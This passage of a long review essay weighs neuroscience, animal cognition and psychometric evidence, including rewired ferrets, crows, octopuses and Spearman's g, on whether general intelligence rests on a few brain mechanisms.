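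One way to test the hypothesis is to give an area input from a different sense and see what it learns. Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with ferrets, whose brains are very immature at birth. One day after birth, surgeons cut off the sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus and destroyed a midbrain region where many fibres from the eyes normally end. Some of those fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus, which relayed visual signals to the auditory cortex. The surgeons left the connections between thalamus and cortex intact.

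Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, examined the ferrets as adults. In a normal primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most signals from the eyes, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle. Neighbouring neurons prefer similar angles, so they form a map of preferred angles. The map contains "pinwheels", points around which neurons preferring all the angles are arranged like the blades of a toy windmill.

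| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for one angle | Sharp | About equally sharp | No visual response |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| Patches of cells connected to one small spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |

The rewired cortex had therefore developed both the responses and some of the wiring of a visual area. The maps came from only four rewired ferrets and three normal ones, but the differences were large. However, the rewired neurons responded more weakly than normal visual neurons, and each covered a larger part of the scene. Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" than a normal visual cortex.

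The group also tested whether the ferrets could use this cortex to see. They rewired only one hemisphere and trained the animals to respond differently to sounds and lights, showing the lights in the part of the field of view that the normal hemisphere processed. They then showed lights in the part that only the rewired pathway covered. The ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to lights, and mostly stopped doing so after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones, though they could not see stripes as fine as a normal ferret can.

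These results spread widely among AI researchers as evidence for a single cortical algorithm, partly through Jeff Hawkins's popular book *On Intelligence* (2004). Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, think this conclusion goes too far. Vision and hearing both involve recognising patterns, so their first cortical areas may well work alike while other areas work differently. The surgery also relied on the visual and auditory pathways sharing some of the chemical signals that guide growing nerve fibres. They found no published report of anyone since then successfully rerouting vision to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex, which takes part in planning.

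Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, go further and deny that any cortical area can take on a new kind of computation, even early in life. They point out that the ferrets' main task was to notice a light, which does not require the map of angles. On their reading, the auditory cortex could already perform a computation general enough to work on sounds or sights. Sur's group had suggested much the same explanation.

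On this reading, the ferret experiments are good evidence for a narrower version of Mountcastle's hypothesis, but poor evidence that any area can do any job. If an auditory area can handle visual signals because it works in nearly the same way as a visual area, then at least the primary sensory areas share a procedure.

### Language in the visual cortex of blind people

Language differs from vision much more than hearing does. If the visual cortex of people born blind can learn to process language, that would be stronger evidence for a single learning procedure than the ferret experiments are.

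In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that blind people use their primary visual cortex when they read Braille by touch. *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* cites several later studies in which activity in blind people's visual cortex rose with the complexity of the language they heard. In *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind* (2018), Van Ackeren, Barbero and colleagues recorded brain activity while people listened to intelligible and unintelligible speech. In people blind from an early age, the primary visual cortex followed the rhythm of speech more closely when they could understand it, so it was responding to more than sound.

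An area can be active during a task without contributing to it, so researchers have also looked at what happens when its activity stops or changes. When Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses in 1997 to briefly disrupt the back of the brain, blind people made more errors reading Braille. In a later study, similar pulses made people born blind worse at thinking of a verb to go with a noun, and most of their errors were in meaning. In 2000 Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a skilled Braille reader, blind from birth, who had strokes on both sides of the back of her brain. Afterwards she could feel the dots but could no longer read them.

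Makin and Krakauer are not convinced, because the effect of a magnetic pulse can spread to other parts of the brain. They also find it suspicious that pulses over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the touch area did, since nobody thinks the visual cortex has become the main area for touch. The stroke patient is harder to dismiss, but she is one person, and strokes can damage the connections between other areas.

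Another possibility is that everyone's visual cortex receives some information about language, and that blindness merely strengthens this input. *Spoken language processing activates the primary visual cortex* reports that sighted people's primary visual cortex responded more to sentences they could understand than to the same kind of speech played backwards. But *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found no activity above the resting level when sighted people heard single words. It did find such activity in blind people, though the pattern revealed little about which word they had heard. The two studies used different comparisons, so they don't strictly contradict each other. It remains unclear how much of blind people's ability is already present in sighted people.

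Neither possibility requires a special mechanism. *Visual cortex recruitment during language processing in blind individuals* describes a computer model of the areas for vision and language that used Hebbian learning, a simple rule that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. The circuits that represented words spread into the model's visual areas when it received no visual input, but not when it did. *Prevalence of increases in functional connectivity in visual, somatosensory and language areas* found that, in people born blind, activity in five visual regions was more closely linked with activity in Broca's area, a frontal region important for speech. Ordinary learning over existing connections could explain both results, although the model shows only that such learning would be sufficient.

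Those existing connections also restrict what an area can learn. One region of visual cortex responds to pictures of bodies, and in blind people the same region responds when they feel models of hands. Deaf cats provide a clearer case, because researchers can switch off part of the cortex by cooling it. When they cooled a region of auditory cortex that hearing cats use to locate sounds, deaf cats could no longer turn properly towards lights on the opposite side, though hearing cats still could. In deaf cats, the region was still used to locate things, but by sight instead of hearing. Cooling the deaf cats' primary auditory cortex did not affect their vision.

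Makin and Krakauer also cite children born with cataracts who had them removed as late as age 12. The children could see something immediately and even experienced some of the usual visual illusions. This should not have happened if language or touch had completely taken over their visual cortex.

A piece of cortex cannot learn just anything, but we would expect this even if the whole cortex used one learning procedure, provided the main connections were largely inborn. An area connected to regions that control the hands would learn about hands, whether the information came from the eyes or the fingers.

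In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys that had never seen a face, because the staff who reared them wore masks, did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, though they did develop patches for hands. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found that people born blind had a face region in the usual place, which responded when they felt models of faces. Both results fit the idea that inborn connections determine where a face area can form and experience determines whether it does.

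### Different cells and wiring

The best evidence against Mountcastle comes from counts of neurons in the cortex. In 1980 Andrew Rockel and colleagues reported that a narrow strip through the cortex contained about 110 neurons in nearly every area and species they examined, except in the primary visual cortex of primates, which had more than twice as many. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found in 2008 that the number of neurons under a given patch of surface varied about threefold among primate species, so the units are evidently not identical copies.

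Marcus and colleagues list many other differences.

- The motor cortex, which controls movement, has no distinct layer 4, the main entry point for signals in sensory areas.
- In sensory areas, strong local connections run upwards from layer 4. In the motor cortex the strongest run downwards from layer 2 to layer 5.
- Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the small knobs that receive signals, as neurons in the primary visual areas.
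- Most connections between cortical neurons weaken briefly with repeated use, but some in the frontal cortex strengthen, which may help people keep something in mind.
- About three quarters of the cells that inhibit other neurons in the primary visual cortex belong to one broad type, while a different type is the most common in the prefrontal cortex.

Many of these differences do not depend on what an animal sees or hears. According to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, the cortex begins as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Gradients of chemical signals then divide it into regions, and neural activity helps form the finer structure. Other researchers have found genes that are active in only some areas before any fibres arrive from the thalamus.

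Marcus and colleagues conclude that the cortex may contain a varied set of reusable computations, like the basic instructions of a computer chip. Their tentative list of ten includes perceptual computations, such as classifying an image quickly, as well as holding information in memory, putting events in order and choosing an action. It also includes variable binding, which means temporarily attaching a particular item to a general role. To understand "the dog chased the cat", a listener has to assign "dog" to the role of chaser, and must be able to assign "cat" to that role in the next sentence.

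They regard the list as a preliminary guess, and there are several competing explanations of how neurons carry out many of the computations on it. If ten computations accounted for most of what the human cortex does, Mountcastle would be wrong, but the few-mechanisms view might still be right, because ten is a small number.

Supporters of one procedure can also reply that the areas run it with different settings. Designers of artificial neural networks change the number of connections or the speed of learning without changing the basic method, and evolution might have done the same. This is plausible for the number of spines, but less convincing for short-term changes in the connections themselves, which could alter what a circuit computes. Supporters also need to limit what counts as a setting, because if every difference does, no observation could refute the hypothesis.

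Studies of gene activity support both sides. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues sorted cells from two distant areas of mouse cortex into 133 types. The two areas shared most types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron, which carry signals onward, occurred in only one of them. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared eight areas of human cortex and found the same 24 broad classes of cell in all of them. The proportions varied, and the primary visual cortex had some specialised cells of its own.

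Marcus and colleagues observe that after forty years, neuroscientists still don't agree on what the common computation is. They take this as a reason to doubt that it exists. Byrnes acknowledges the disagreement and mentions dozens of conflicting theories about the six layers, but he takes it to mean that the algorithm has yet to be discovered. The lack of agreement is weak evidence for either conclusion, since a single algorithm can be hard to identify from the activity of billions of neurons.

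### A large part that learns and a small part that steers

Jacob Cannell, a software developer who writes about AI and neuroscience, set out a version of the single-procedure view in his 2015 online essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He argued against Cosmides and Tooby's modular view of the mind and proposed that people learn all their important mental algorithms. In his account, people are born with a learning system, a reward system, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. He compared the cortex to a set of general-purpose processors, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath it, to a central processor that learns to control them.

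Cannell pointed out that a brain region's size is a poor guide to the complexity of its inborn design. Genes can specify a small circuit and a rule for repeating it, so a large area may need no more instructions than a small one. He was less careful with the ferrets, and wrote that auditory cortex can become visual cortex "just by receiving visual data". He also cited, as proof of the one-algorithm hypothesis, computer models in which many different learning algorithms, trained on natural images or sounds, produced responses like those in the cortex. But if many algorithms lead to the same responses, finding those responses in two areas does not show that both use the same algorithm.

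In a series of essays in 2022, Byrnes gave a more detailed division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts with no useful knowledge of the world, and a steering subsystem, which is mostly built in. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, the striatum (part of the basal ganglia) and the cerebellum, along with the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and most of the amygdala, which is involved in fear. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger, thirst and other drives, and the brainstem, which joins the rest of the brain to the spinal cord. Byrnes estimates that the learning subsystem makes up 96 per cent of the human brain by volume.

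Byrnes claims that the cortex learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are of no use to the animal until it has learned something. He accepts that genes determine its layers, its learning rules and its main connections. On this view, a newborn's cortex is like a new hard drive, which has an elaborate design but no files.

The steering subsystem guides this learning by supplying rewards and other training signals, as when a hungry baby tastes something sweet. It also influences what the learning subsystem learns from. For example, newborn babies turn their eyes towards simple face-like patterns, probably using circuits below the cortex. A crude detector like this would ensure that a baby looks at many faces, from which the cortex could learn the details.

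This arrangement would explain how evolution could give people particular desires even though genes cannot specify in advance what each person will learn, such as which neurons will represent their best friend. Those neurons acquire that meaning only through experience. Genes can, however, build a circuit that responds to a smile or a gentle touch, and the learning subsystem can then learn who provides them.

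Byrnes finds support in the human brain cell atlas that Kimberly Siletti, Sten Linnarsson and colleagues published in 2023. They measured gene activity in more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in three donors' brains, then sorted the cells into 461 groups and 3,313 subgroups. Neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain, which include the brainstem, were especially varied. The much larger cortex had less variety than its size might suggest.

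Byrnes thinks his division explains this. A general learning system can repeat a few kinds of cell billions of times, but a region with separate inborn circuits for swallowing, flinching, thirst and many other functions needs chemically distinct cells, so that each connects to the right partners. Marblestone, who had argued in 2014 for a varied cortex, spoke favourably of Byrnes's division in a 2025 conversation with Patel and cited the variety of cells as evidence for it.

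The pattern has other possible explanations. The atlas's groups largely reflect where cells originate in the embryo, and the brainstem develops from many separate zones. The atlas also used adult brains, so it could miss genes that guide cortical wiring before birth and then switch off. Marcus and colleagues had proposed that such signals might fine-tune the connections in each area, leaving circuits that look alike but compute different things. So the atlas fits Byrnes's account well but doesn't rule out theirs.

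### Zador's genomic bottleneck

In his 2019 paper *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that learning plays a smaller role and that most animal behaviour depends on inborn wiring, which evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. He observed that many animals are competent soon after birth. A foal can walk within hours, and a young spider can hunt without being taught. He also thought that people learn from too few examples for learning to explain most of what they can do. Even a child who asked for the name of something every second would get only about 30 million answers a year.

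One of his examples was the burrowing of North American mice. Oldfield mice dig a long entrance tunnel and an escape tunnel, while the closely related deer mice dig a short burrow with no escape tunnel. In 2013 Jesse Weber, Hopi Hoekstra and colleagues showed that mice raised in a laboratory, with no chance to learn to dig, built the burrow typical of their species. They then crossed the two species and traced much of the difference to a few regions of the genome.

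Zador calls the mismatch between a small genome and a brain's many connections the genomic bottleneck. He, Alexei Koulakov and colleagues tested whether useful inborn ability could be inherited despite this bottleneck. They first released the work in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2024. Their method has four steps.

1. Each unit in a neural network receives a short label, which plays the role of the chemical markers on a real neuron.
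2. A much smaller network, the "genome", takes the labels of any two units and calculates the strength of the connection between them.
3. The researchers build the large network from these calculations and test it before it has learned anything. They then train it in the usual way.
4. They adjust the small network so that the next large network will start out closer to the trained one, and repeat the process over many generations.

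In one test, the large network had to recognise handwritten digits. The researchers generated its roughly 600,000 connections from a "genome" of about 2,000 numbers, some 300 times fewer. The resulting network identified more than 90 per cent of the digits correctly before any training of its own. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and a fully trained network reaches about 98. With more complex images, networks built this way were also better at learning a new but related task. They had no such advantage with the simple digits.

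This experiment exposes a gap in a common argument from the size of the genome. Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that the brain's algorithm must be simple enough to fit in the genome. That is true, but it does not follow that the genome contains only a learning algorithm. A small genome can also describe a good deal of ability if the wiring behind that ability is regular enough for a short rule to capture.

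The comparison with real brains has limits. To fit in the genome, a list of the human brain's connections would have to shrink by a factor of more than half a million, not 300. Recognising ten digits is also a narrow ability, and nobody has shown that a similar rule could encode the wiring for a language or a trade.

Byrnes replies to Zador that inborn abilities belong mostly to the steering subsystem. A 1976 experiment supports him. Lars-Magnus Bjursten and colleagues removed the cerebral cortex of newborn kittens and raised them to adulthood. The cats ate, drank, groomed themselves, mated and cared for kittens. Two of them learned to choose between visual patterns in a maze. Much of a cat's inborn behaviour and some simple learning therefore don't need a cortex.

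This does not establish that the cortex learns from scratch. Sharma and colleagues mention that the stripes of visual cortex that favour one eye or the other can form without input from the eyes. Makin and Krakauer say that the cortical map of the body is largely in place at birth. Byrnes can treat both as part of the inborn layout, since a baby born with a map of its body must still learn to reach for a cup. But the more inborn layout he allows, the less he disagrees with Zador. Zador does not deny that animals learn, and a repeated cortical circuit is the sort of regularity that would help a brain design pass through his bottleneck.

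### Three meanings of "small"

The argument from evolution concludes that general intelligence rests on a small part of what is in a human brain. Whether this is true depends partly on how one measures the size of that part.

If "small" refers to the genetic description, the conclusion could well be right. One cortical circuit, a rule for repeating it and some settings for each area might need few genetic instructions. The brainstem's many cell types suggest that inborn drives and reflexes need more. Ten different cortical computations would need more instructions than a single one, but perhaps not many more. Nobody has measured how much of the genome is involved, and many of the same genes help to build both the cortex and the brainstem.

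The role of built-in circuitry is less clear, because Byrnes and Zador disagree about it. Byrnes holds that the cortex has almost no inborn circuits for particular tasks, so people's ability at physics would not come from circuits that evolution prepared in detail. Zador holds that a great deal of such circuitry may lie behind even a child's quick learning. An engineer who wanted to include only what is essential could leave most of it out if Byrnes is right, but perhaps not if Zador is.

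If Byrnes is right, the conclusion is wrong by volume, because the part that learns takes up nearly the whole brain. The difference is even larger by neuron count, because the cortex and cerebellum contain so many neurons that the steering subsystem can have at most one or two per cent of the total.

But people do not need all of this tissue. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum, which normally contains most of the brain's neurons. She walked unsteadily and slurred her speech, but she was married and had a daughter. Makin and Krakauer describe another person, born without a left temporal lobe, whose right hemisphere handled language.

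For someone building an AI, the length of the genetic description is the closest guide to how much they have to invent, while the volume of tissue better indicates how much computing power the result might need. The two can differ because a short program can require a very large computer. Neither measure shows that an AI must use the cortex's program, and some animals appear to reason well without a six-layered cortex.

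## Crows and octopuses: intelligence in differently built brains

All mammals inherited a neocortex from the same ancestors, so comparing mammals with one another cannot show whether an intelligent brain needs one. Birds and octopuses provide a better test. Humans and crows last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. The last ancestor that humans share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*

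### Crows that choose tools in advance

New Caledonian crows make tools from sticks and leaves in the wild. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) tested in three stages whether the crows could choose the right tool for a task they could no longer see. Before the test, they taught the crows to use three devices. A stick pushed meat out of a tube, a stone knocked down a platform with meat on it, and a hook worked a feeding machine when a crow dropped it into a slot.

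1. The crow saw one of the devices with meat inside for a minute, then moved to another compartment.
2. Five minutes later, it chose one of five objects: a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball or a small piece of apple.
3. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the device with the object it had chosen.

The crows practised this routine with the tube, which needed the stick. In the test they saw either the platform or the feeding machine, so the right tool kept changing and the stick was always wrong. Choosing at random would give about two correct answers in ten. Of the four crows tested, one scored nine, two scored seven and one scored three. Five others did not complete the training.

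Three successful birds are a small sample. Boeckle and colleagues also admit they cannot completely rule out simpler learning. A crow that had come to associate the platform with stones could remember the platform and pick up a stone without imagining the future. It would still have to remember what it saw and ignore the tool that had recently brought it the most food.

In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave crows a harder task that required using one tool to get another. In one version, a crow had to use a short stick to pull a stone out of a tube, then drop the stone onto a platform to release meat. A wooden screen hid each stage from the others, and one compartment held a second stick that was no use. Eleven crows tried this version first. Four of them quickly reached 16 correct trials out of 20, and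 four more did so within 43 trials.

A crow could pass this test by learning to always fetch a second tool. The next experiment therefore included trials in which the crow had to take a stone straight to the food and ignore the other tools. Three of the eight crows tested mastered both tasks within 60 trials, and a fourth needed 69.

Gruber and colleagues call their results conclusive evidence that birds can plan several steps ahead. That seems too strong, since most of the crows needed a lot of practice and did worse when the first tool was a stone. A crow named Saturn got all 20 trials right in the first experiment but failed the second, and was probably the same Saturn that scored three out of ten in the other study. Still, the best performances are hard to explain without some memory of hidden objects and what they are for.

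Other tasks provide some evidence of planning. Carrion crows can learn to give a set number of calls on cue, and *Investigating Menzerath’s law in crows and humans during cued vocal ‘counting’* reports that the sound of the first call predicts how many will follow. Scrub jays stored food where they had learned to expect no breakfast, but *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that the result did not replicate in Canada jays.

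### Small brains with many neurons

Birds have no six-layered cortex. Most of their pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the neocortex in mammals, consists of dense clusters of neurons. For much of the twentieth century, anatomists thought these clusters controlled mainly instinctive behaviour.

In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz, Pavel Němec and colleagues counted the neurons of 28 bird species with the method Herculano-Houzel had used on mammals. Songbirds (which include crows) and parrots had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight (Chappell 2016, *Bird brains*).

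| Animal | Weight of brain | Neurons in the pallium (birds) or cortex (monkeys) |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 1.1 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.9 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 1.7 billion |

Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than mammals do. For every neuron in the cerebellum, parrots have 1.6 in the pallium, while mammals have about 0.26 in the cortex, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*. So ravens and monkeys have similar numbers of neurons in the part of the brain that matters most for planning, even though a monkey's brain is several times heavier.

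Chappell describes a test of self-control in which an animal has to reach food through the open end of a transparent tube instead of pecking or grabbing at the side. Ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains are more than 25 times as large and whose cortex has five or six times as many neurons as a raven's pallium. Neuron count therefore cannot be all that matters, unless the task was too easy to separate the two species. Chappell also warns that some birds improved during the test, perhaps because they were getting used to transparent objects.

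### The same circuit built in different ways

A bird's pallium is more like a mammal's cortex than it looks. In both birds and mammals, one group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a second combines them, and a third sends signals to the rest of the brain. In 2020 Martin Stacho, Onur Güntürkün and colleagues traced nerve fibres in pigeons and barn owls. In sensory areas, they found fibres crossing at right angles and a circuit that repeated across the tissue, much as in mammalian cortex.

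Birds and mammals may have inherited the circuit from their common ancestor and then evolved different arrangements of it, or each may have evolved the circuit separately. To find out which, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied how the circuit develops (*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, 2025). Amniotes include mammals, birds and reptiles. The researchers injected chicken embryos, gecko embryos and pregnant mice with a chemical that marks newly formed neurons, which showed when and where each part of the circuit arose.

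In one of the chick's two main circuits, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, whereas in the mouse other neurons form before them. The chick builds that circuit in a region of the embryo that in mammals produces mostly the amygdala and areas for smell. The chick also needs at least two kinds of progenitor cell to make the circuit's neurons, while a single mouse progenitor can produce every type. Geckos have one circuit that forms in the mouse's order and another that forms in the chick's.

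Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately, but say they cannot rule out a common origin. They assume that an inherited circuit would still develop in the same way, but evolution can sometimes change how an embryo builds a structure without changing the result much.

Two studies published at the same time found more similarity between birds and mammals. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025) compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. Neurons in one part of the bird pallium, the mesopallium, most resembled those in the deep layers of mammalian cortex. *Complex Evolution* (Heidelberg University, 2025) reports that a team at the university compared gene activity in chickens, mice and reptiles and concluded that these neurons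 probably do have a common origin. All three studies found that inhibitory neurons had changed much less than excitatory ones.

In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who worked on the study of embryos, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison fits the mixed evidence, because birds and bats inherited the bones of the forelimb from a common ancestor but evolved wings from them separately. Birds and mammals may likewise have inherited some types of neuron and arranged them into similar circuits independently.

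Under either explanation, crows show that planning of this kind does not require a six-layered sheet. It is harder to say whether it requires the circuit. If the circuit evolved twice, it is probably a particularly good arrangement. But crows cannot show whether an animal could plan this way without the circuit if birds and mammals inherited it from a common ancestor. The circuit alone is not enough for planning like a crow's, because chickens and geckos also have versions of it.

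### Octopuses and their arms

Octopuses are a more independent test, because their ancestors separated from ours long before either line had a large brain. But few laboratories keep them, and most species live for only a year or two. No experiment with octopuses has been as strict as the planning experiments with crows.

In the best-known experiment on octopus learning, published in 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one, then let untrained octopuses watch them from a neighbouring tank. The watchers mostly attacked the same ball and learned faster than the trained animals had. This surprised biologists, because octopuses are largely solitary. Seeing another octopus attack a ball may have made the watchers more interested in that ball, which would be a much simpler kind of learning than imitation.

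An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and roughly two thirds of them are in its arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre, Binyamin Hochner and colleagues cut the connection between an arm and the brain and stimulated the arm's main nerve. The arm extended almost exactly as it does in an intact animal, so the arms can control the details of some movements without the brain. The brain can also take control of an arm. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick, Hochner and colleagues built a transparent maze in which an octopus had to guide one arm to food by sight, and most of the octopuses learned to do it.

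Octopuses most closely resemble mammals in how they store memories. In the vertical lobe, a part of the octopus brain important for learning, connections grow stronger after heavy use and stay that way. Mammals have a similar process in the hippocampus, though the chemistry differs. In 2008 Tal Shomrat, Hochner and colleagues used electrical pulses to strengthen the octopus connections as far as they would go, which left little room for learning to change them. The next day, these octopuses were worse at remembering that attacking a ball brought an electric shock.

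Octopuses and mammals therefore seem to share a learning procedure despite having very different brains, as we would expect if the procedure matters more than the brain's layout. But the procedure cannot explain intelligence by itself, since sea slugs also learn by strengthening connections between neurons.

### What an observer can infer from having evolved

Some people argue that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it too. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that however improbable it is that intelligence evolves, anyone who asks about it will live on a planet where it did.

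Of a million planets with life, half might produce a civilisation if intelligence is easy to evolve, but only one if it is hard. In either case, any scientist looking back would see that evolution had produced her species, so she could not tell from this whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve.

Suppose she also finds clever animals on a distant branch of her planet's evolutionary tree, as crows and octopuses are on ours. She could have existed without them, so finding them is evidence about how easily clever brains evolve. Perhaps half of all civilisations would have such neighbours if clever brains evolve easily from simple worms, but only one in a thousand if they evolve by great luck. Finding them would then multiply the odds of easy evolution over great luck by 500.

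This reasoning treats the scientist as a random sample from all observers who exist, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, that one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers like oneself. On that view, the scientist should think it 500,000 times as likely that intelligence is easy, before she has looked at any animals. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence, so they consider the evidence under both assumptions.

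Evidence from animal intelligence only partly avoids the problem. Crows, octopuses and humans all inherited neurons from their common ancestor, and the evolution of neurons may have taken extraordinary luck. That ancestor may also have had some less obvious trait that made large brains possible later. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins and some controlling genes already present in a common ancestor.

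### The remaining distance to human intelligence

Crows and octopuses show that very different brains can support capable minds, but none of these animals has anything like human general intelligence, so they do not directly show that a brain without a neocortex could learn physics. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that do not easily extend to other tasks. A crow's way of thinking might likewise be hard to build on, although nobody has found a reason why it would be.

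The lack of a second species with human abilities is only weak evidence that the last step was hard. The first species to develop advanced technology may prevent others from doing the same by taking over their habitats or driving them to extinction.

Shulman and Bostrom get more information from timing. They define a hard step as an evolutionary change so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where every hard step happens in time, the steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over the planet's history. Suppose there were five on Earth and the last one produced human intelligence. The other four would be scattered at random over about 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell within the last six million is about

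4 × 6 million ÷ 4.5 billion ≈ 0.5 per cent.

They conclude that there has very probably been at most one hard step since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Human intelligence therefore probably didn't need a long series of lucky accidents after the split. But this limit applies only to extremely improbable changes, and hundreds of ordinary improvements could have occurred in the same six million years.

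## Test scores: one general factor, many possible causes

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Either a single ability behind every test or a large number of small, separate abilities would produce this pattern, so it isn't direct evidence for the few-mechanisms view.

### How Spearman found a single factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904, after comparing English schoolchildren's marks with their ability to tell musical notes apart. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relation. Marks in classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even French marks and musical pitch scores correlated at 0.65. Psychologists have since found positive correlations in nearly every collection of mental tests.

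Spearman supposed that each test depends partly on one general ability and partly on something unique to that test. A number called a loading shows how closely a test follows the general ability, and the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 would have correlations of

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

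A researcher has only the correlations and must calculate the loadings from them. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.54 and dividing by 0.48 gives 0.81, the square of the first test's loading. With four or more tests, there are several ways to calculate each loading, and they agree only if all the correlations fit the pattern. Spearman's correlations fitted well enough to convince him that he had found a single general factor, which psychologists call *g*.

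According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in test scores (the usual measure of how much scores differ between people). Narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, account for much of the rest. *g* does not depend much on the choice of tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research in which the general factors from different sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95.

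Krakauer distinguishes this statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes, from the claim that one thing in the mind causes it. Spearman thought the cause was a kind of mental energy, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* notes that a later proposal was mental speed. But there need not be a single cause, because a general factor can summarise test scores without causing them, just as a cost-of-living index summarises hundreds of prices without causing them.

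### Thomson's many small abilities

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, used dice to make up test scores with no general factor behind them, and the scores still had the pattern of correlations that Spearman had found. Thomson later argued that the mind has a great many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. As *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains, every bond has the same chance of being in the sample.

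Suppose there are 1,000 small, uncorrelated abilities, and a test score is the sum of a person's strengths in the abilities the test uses. If two tests each use a random 500, they share about 250. Those 250 account for half the variance in each score, so the tests correlate at 0.5. If one test uses 600 abilities and the other 400, they share about 240, and the correlation is 240 ÷ √(600 × 400), or 0.49.

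In general, if there are *N* abilities and two tests use shares *p* and *q* of them, the correlation is about

*Npq* ÷ √(*Np* × *Nq*) = √(*pq*) = √*p* × √*q*.

As in Spearman's theory, this is the product of the two tests' loadings, where each loading is √*p*. Tests that use 81, 64 and 36 per cent of the abilities have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and therefore the same three correlations as before. Spearman's method would find a general factor in these scores even though nobody in the example has a general ability, so we cannot tell from the correlations alone which theory is right.

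Thomson's model requires a lot of overlap between tests. If each test used only a tenth of the mind's abilities, as each job used a tenth of the tools in the toolbox example, the correlations would be around 0.1, far below what psychologists find. But it is hard to believe that repeating a string of digits uses half of the mind's abilities. Brain injuries can also destroy one skill and leave others nearly intact, which suggests that the skills have less in common than the model requires. Even so, *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* considers the model hard to dismiss, because it seems impossible to make a test that measures only one thing.

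### Mutualism and process overlap

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities become correlated because they help one another develop, a theory they called mutualism. A child who knows more words understands more explanations, which helps her reason, and better reasoning helps her work out the meanings of new words. The researchers took their equations from ecology, where two species can help each other grow.

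A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose a child's vocabulary *x* and reasoning *y* depend on separate potentials *a* and *b*, and each ability also gains a quarter of the level that the other reaches:

*x* = *a* + *y*/4 and *y* = *b* + *x*/4.

If *a* and *b* vary equally and are unrelated, *x* and *y* still correlate at 0.47. A psychologist who tested only adults could easily mistake this correlation for evidence of a common cause.

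In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who started out better at reasoning gained more vocabulary. This fits mutualism, though a third factor, such as better schooling, could have helped with both. Training studies support the theory less, because people who practise memory exercises for weeks get better at those exercises but rarely at reasoning. Abilities might take years to improve each other, or only some of them might do so.

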